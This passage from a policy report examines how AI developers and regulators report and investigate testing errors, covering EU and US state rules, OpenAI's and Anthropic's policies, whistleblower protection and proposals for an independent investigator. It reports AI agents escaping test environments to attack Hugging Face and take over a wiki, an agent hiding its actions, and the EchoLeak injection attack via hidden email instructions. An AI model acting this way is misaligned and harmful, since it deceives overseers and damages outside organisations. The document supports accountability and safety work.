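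Kroll and colleagues think the most important factor is whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, instead of debating it each time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which makes a pause the default after a severe alert, is one such agreement. A comparable rule for releases would specify which findings stop a launch and who can lift the stop. That person should not also be responsible for the launch date.

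## What must AI developers investigate and report after an error?

Much of what the public knows about the testing errors of 2026 comes from accounts that developers chose to publish. The European Union and several American states also legally require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have set further rules for themselves. Most of these rules depend on what a model did or how much harm followed, so a developer can make a serious error in a test and, by luck, not have to report it.

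| Rule | What triggers a report | Errors inside testing | Root-cause analysis | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Covered if they lead to such an event, though the law excludes some testing before release | Required | The EU's AI Office |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Injury, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Covered only if they lead to one of these | Not required | State authorities |
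| OpenAI's process of September 2026 | Misbehaviour by a model | Covered only if the model misbehaves | An investigation where needed | The public, if OpenAI decides to publish |
| Anthropic's policy | A suspected breach of the policy | Covered if the error breaks the policy | An investigation | Executives and the board |

### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), these laws and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.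 The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI and that OpenAI had arguably not designed the test to elicit such behaviour. Varghese has since reported, in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, that the agent tried to hide its actions, which strengthens the case for deception. The condition about catastrophe is harder to meet, because the damage was small and many improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk of catastrophe.

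The incidents in Irregular's test environment fit the definition even less well. The models reached real organisations through a connection that was already open, so they did not have to deceive anyone to get out of the environment. If this reading is right, Anthropic had no duty to report the incidents under these laws.

A narrow definition of reportable events spares officials from reading many trivial reports. But a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require companies to know this before they report, even though reports are supposed to help establish it. They would instead base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. The duty would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking,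 and failures of safety or security.

The reports can be very short. In California, a developer has 15 days to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a report that briefly describes the incident and states when it happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. For example, a developer whose agent left its test environment could meet these requirements with one paragraph that doesn't mention that staff had seen the same behaviour six weeks earlier.

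California also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it doesn't require them to report the violation. A company that thoroughly investigates its own non-compliance may therefore produce evidence for a penalty it would have avoided by investigating less.

### What the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. These are events that lead to deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. A separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, applies once those systems are on the market and is mostly irrelevant to safety evaluations.

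The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July, because it connected the break-in with its own models on 20 July.

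The Code is the only one of these legal regimes that requires a root-cause analysis. The developer must describe the chain of events, the model outputs that led to the incident, and the factors behind those outputs, including any safeguards that failed. It must keep the records for at least five years. But the developer could meet the root-cause requirement with a good account of the model and the failed safeguard. The Code does not explicitly require it to explain who set any deadline or why staff let a run continue.

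The rules are also unclear about testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Code, however, covers serious incidents throughout a model's life. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, so it could argue that the exclusion applied. A regulator could reply that an attack on a real company is no longer just a test.

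Other events fall between the Code's categories. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it, and later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that an agent-filled wiki is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm. Yet anyone investigating the July break-in would want to know about the wiki incident, because it showed agents using outside systems without permission.

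### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise to do

After the wiki case became public, OpenAI set up a process for events that fall short of a security breach. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of earlier misbehaviour. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases go on a slower track with no fixed timetable, Gulf News reports in *OpenAI launches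 framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

OpenAI told Varghese that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, so the worst incident of the year would have had no deadline. OpenAI has good reasons not to rush a full report on such a case, since it may first need to warn other companies and close a weakness before attackers learn about it. It could still set a deadline for a short first notice. OpenAI says it may issue such a notice before it finishes investigating, but does not commit to doing so.

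The new deadlines would still be a large improvement for simpler cases. In one of the six reports, a model uploaded a file to a public website in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. The public learned of it eleven months later. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". The company had often waited until it could combine several cases or include them in the documentation for a new model.

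OpenAI warns that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave and are not a complete list of known cases. Outsiders can use them to learn what can go wrong, but not to calculate the rate of misbehavior or tell whether it is falling. CNA also notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after other people reported them. Fortune (2026) reported safety researchers' doubts about a voluntary framework before OpenAI published it.

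The choice of trigger matters more for human error. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from both insufficient security controls and models improving faster than expected. But only a model's behaviour triggers the process. If an engineer leaves a network route open and the model never finds it, there is no misalignment to report. If staff dismiss a correct warning, the public will hear about it only if a model later misbehaves and the report covers what staff did.

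By contrast, Anthropic's internal procedure for non-compliance allows people's conduct to trigger an investigation even if every model behaved well. But it might not cover an honest mistake that broke no rule, like OpenAI's approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Developers also share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025), citing an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes an information-sharing agreement that covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Exploitable flaws might include a weakness in a test environment. The institute found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement.

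### What protects the people who report

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In Europe, whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act, and signatories to the Code commit not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about severe risks from their models.

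These protections leave out many people who see testing errors. California's provision protects developers' own employees, so it would do little for an engineer at an outside evaluator such as Irregular. An employee who thinks a test environment was badly sealed may also struggle to show that the flaw posed a danger of catastrophe.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation and provides anonymous channels. Under the policy, staff who disagree with a decision are asked to consider whether the people behind it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, according to the policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for ordinary disagreements, but a well-meant, well-argued decision can still be a mistake. The staff who restarted OpenAI's evaluations on 7 July may have met all three conditions, but an employee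 who knew what colleagues had seen in May should still have spoken up.

Under the September process, an employee who is overruled about publishing a case can appeal to senior leaders, but those leaders may have approved the run or release in question. Under Anthropic's policy, complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer also go to a board member, which addresses a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whether or not it was justified, gives employees another reason to want clear written protection.

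All these rules are designed mainly for people who report a danger or someone else's wrongdoing, and they offer less to someone who reports her own error. Suppose the evaluator who ticked "isolation verified" without running the check admits it the next morning. Her employer may be barred from punishing her for speaking but can still punish her for the false tick. The American aviation regulator goes further and waives penalties for many inadvertent violations that pilots report promptly. A developer could promise the same for slips and lapses without waiting for a law.

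### What an investigator would need

People who do report an incident still need to know what to record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for finding the causes when an AI agent does harm. It divides them into three groups:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding that connects the model to its tools.
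- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task. The instructions may be vague or contradictory, a tool may give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain false information or hidden commands.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. The term describes the agent's observable behaviour and doesn't imply that it thinks as people do.

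The groups form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to harm. In the Irregular incidents, the flawed training environments that Anthropic suspects of contributing would be a system factor. The open connection and the false statement that there was no internet access would be contextual factors. A model made an error of understanding when it read the evidence selectively and treated a real company as fictional. Each factor or error calls for a different remedy, which the agent's developer may not be able to carry out.

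To test such explanations, investigators need three kinds of record. Activity logs contain the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the time of each. System documentation identifies the exact model version and records what changed in training or scaffolding. Tool records show what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and any errors. In serious cases, investigators may also need to rerun the same model under the same conditions, as Anthropic did when it resampled its transcripts.

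Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a developer should include in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report could contain edited logs and the model's version, while the developer keeps the full logs, which may include personal data or trade secrets. A common obstacle to investigation is that logs are deleted too soon. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It found its January testing incident in August, so if it had kept evaluation transcripts for only 30 days, the evidence would have been gone.

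The method explains agents much better than it explains the people who test them. It draws on HFACS but, unlike HFACS, has no clear place for a deadline, a staff shortage or a manager's approval. An investigator could use it to identify a misleading prompt and never ask why nobody reviewed the prompt. AI evaluators would need a fourth group of causes for human decisions, and records showing who approved the run and what they had read, who was on call, and what staff wrote to each other at the time.

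The table applies the three kinds of record, and this fourth one, to what companies have published about the main incidents.

| Record | OpenAI on Hugging Face | Anthropic on its cyber evaluations | Irregular on its test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Some reasoning is public; METR and Redwood reviewed seven days | Prompts and reasoning are partly public; METR can examine transcripts | Few details |
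| System documentation | Some of the training history, for an unnamed research model | Results from reruns and an account of flawed training environments | Mostly held by the developers |
| Tool records | A description of the package service and the way out | The open connection, but not the setting at fault | The same omission |
| Human decisions | The advice of 27 June and the restart, but not what the on-call staff knew | Not who was meant to verify isolation | An error, a misunderstanding and time pressure, without specifics |

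The developers' reports are reasonably informative about the models and weakest in the last row. OpenAI's report covers human decisions best. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions the public could not yet answer, including how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before. OpenAI answered both in August, but under these laws it could have left the answers out of a state report.

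Short public reports can also leave the cause of an error unclear. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described what could happen, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

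### Should an independent body investigate?

No public body is known to investigate AI testing errors with the independence, access and legal protection of an aviation investigator. Several organisations have some of these:

- **METR** has broad access at Anthropic, but by agreement. It can't compel a company to hand over evidence or shield an employee who talks to it.
- **The EU's AI Office** can demand documents and evaluate models. It also helps enforce rules that carry fines, so a developer's staff have reason to be guarded with it.
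- **The UK's AI Security Institute** has technical experts but no general power to compel developers. It also runs evaluations, including one in which Mythos 5 attacked an outside project, and could not credibly be the independent investigator of its own test.

The United States once had something similar for cyberattacks. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a serious intrusion into its email service in 2023, and criticised the company's security culture. But it could not compel evidence, and some of its members worked in the industry. It was also not very independent of the government, because the department could easily dismiss all its members, as it did in January 2025.

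The case for a new body is clearest when an error involves more than one company. Irregular's fault affected tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and each developer could investigate mainly its own side. An outside investigator could compare the orders, messages and settings from every company and interview people at each one to establish what they had understood about internet access. It could also examine decisions that embedded evaluators have no mandate to review, such as OpenAI's restart on 7 July.

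Developers would probably object first that the evidence is confidential. It may include unreleased models, training methods and weaknesses that an attacker could use, and privacy law applies to user data. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, so that sensitive files need not leave the company. The investigating body could then publish the causes it found and its recommendations without the sensitive details. But secrecy can hide a weak investigation. Ezell and colleagues call for partial publication or regular reports on trends, so that private findings still lead to public accountability.

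Cost is a smaller problem if the body chooses which incidents to investigate. Suppose developers report 200 incidents a year and the body fully investigates five, with six people working on each for four months. That takes ten person-years, and a few analysts could look for patterns in the rest. Finding investigators would be harder. They need to understand both advanced models and human error, developers can pay them far more, and those who come from a developer may share its assumptions. Aviation investigations often take a year or more, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. Early recommendations would help, and a finding about deadlines or escalation would stay useful longer than one about a particular model.

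The most difficult objection concerns liability. A developer that records its errors in detail may create evidence for a lawsuit against it, and Ezell and colleagues observe that legal uncertainty already discourages thorough records. Lawmakers could keep the body's analysis out of civil cases, as American law does for the NTSB. Companies harmed by a test, as Hugging Face was, might fear losing their best evidence. They would keep more of it if the protection covered only the investigators' conclusions and interviews, and courts could still obtain the original logs and messages. But this narrower protection might not persuade an engineer to talk if she could still lose her job over her messages.

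OpenAI may accept some of this. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Neither shows that OpenAI supports an investigator with the power to read its internal messages.

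Mandatory reporting could come first and would be useful even without a new body. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple early notice and then a fuller report for urgent events, and regular reports for less urgent ones. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report only what its assessments reveal has a reason to assess less. For testing errors, lawmakers could add a duty to report any unintended connection between a test environment and the outside world, whether or not a model used it. Evaluators could count these connections without deciding what a model intended, and officials would learn of a connection before anyone was attacked through it.
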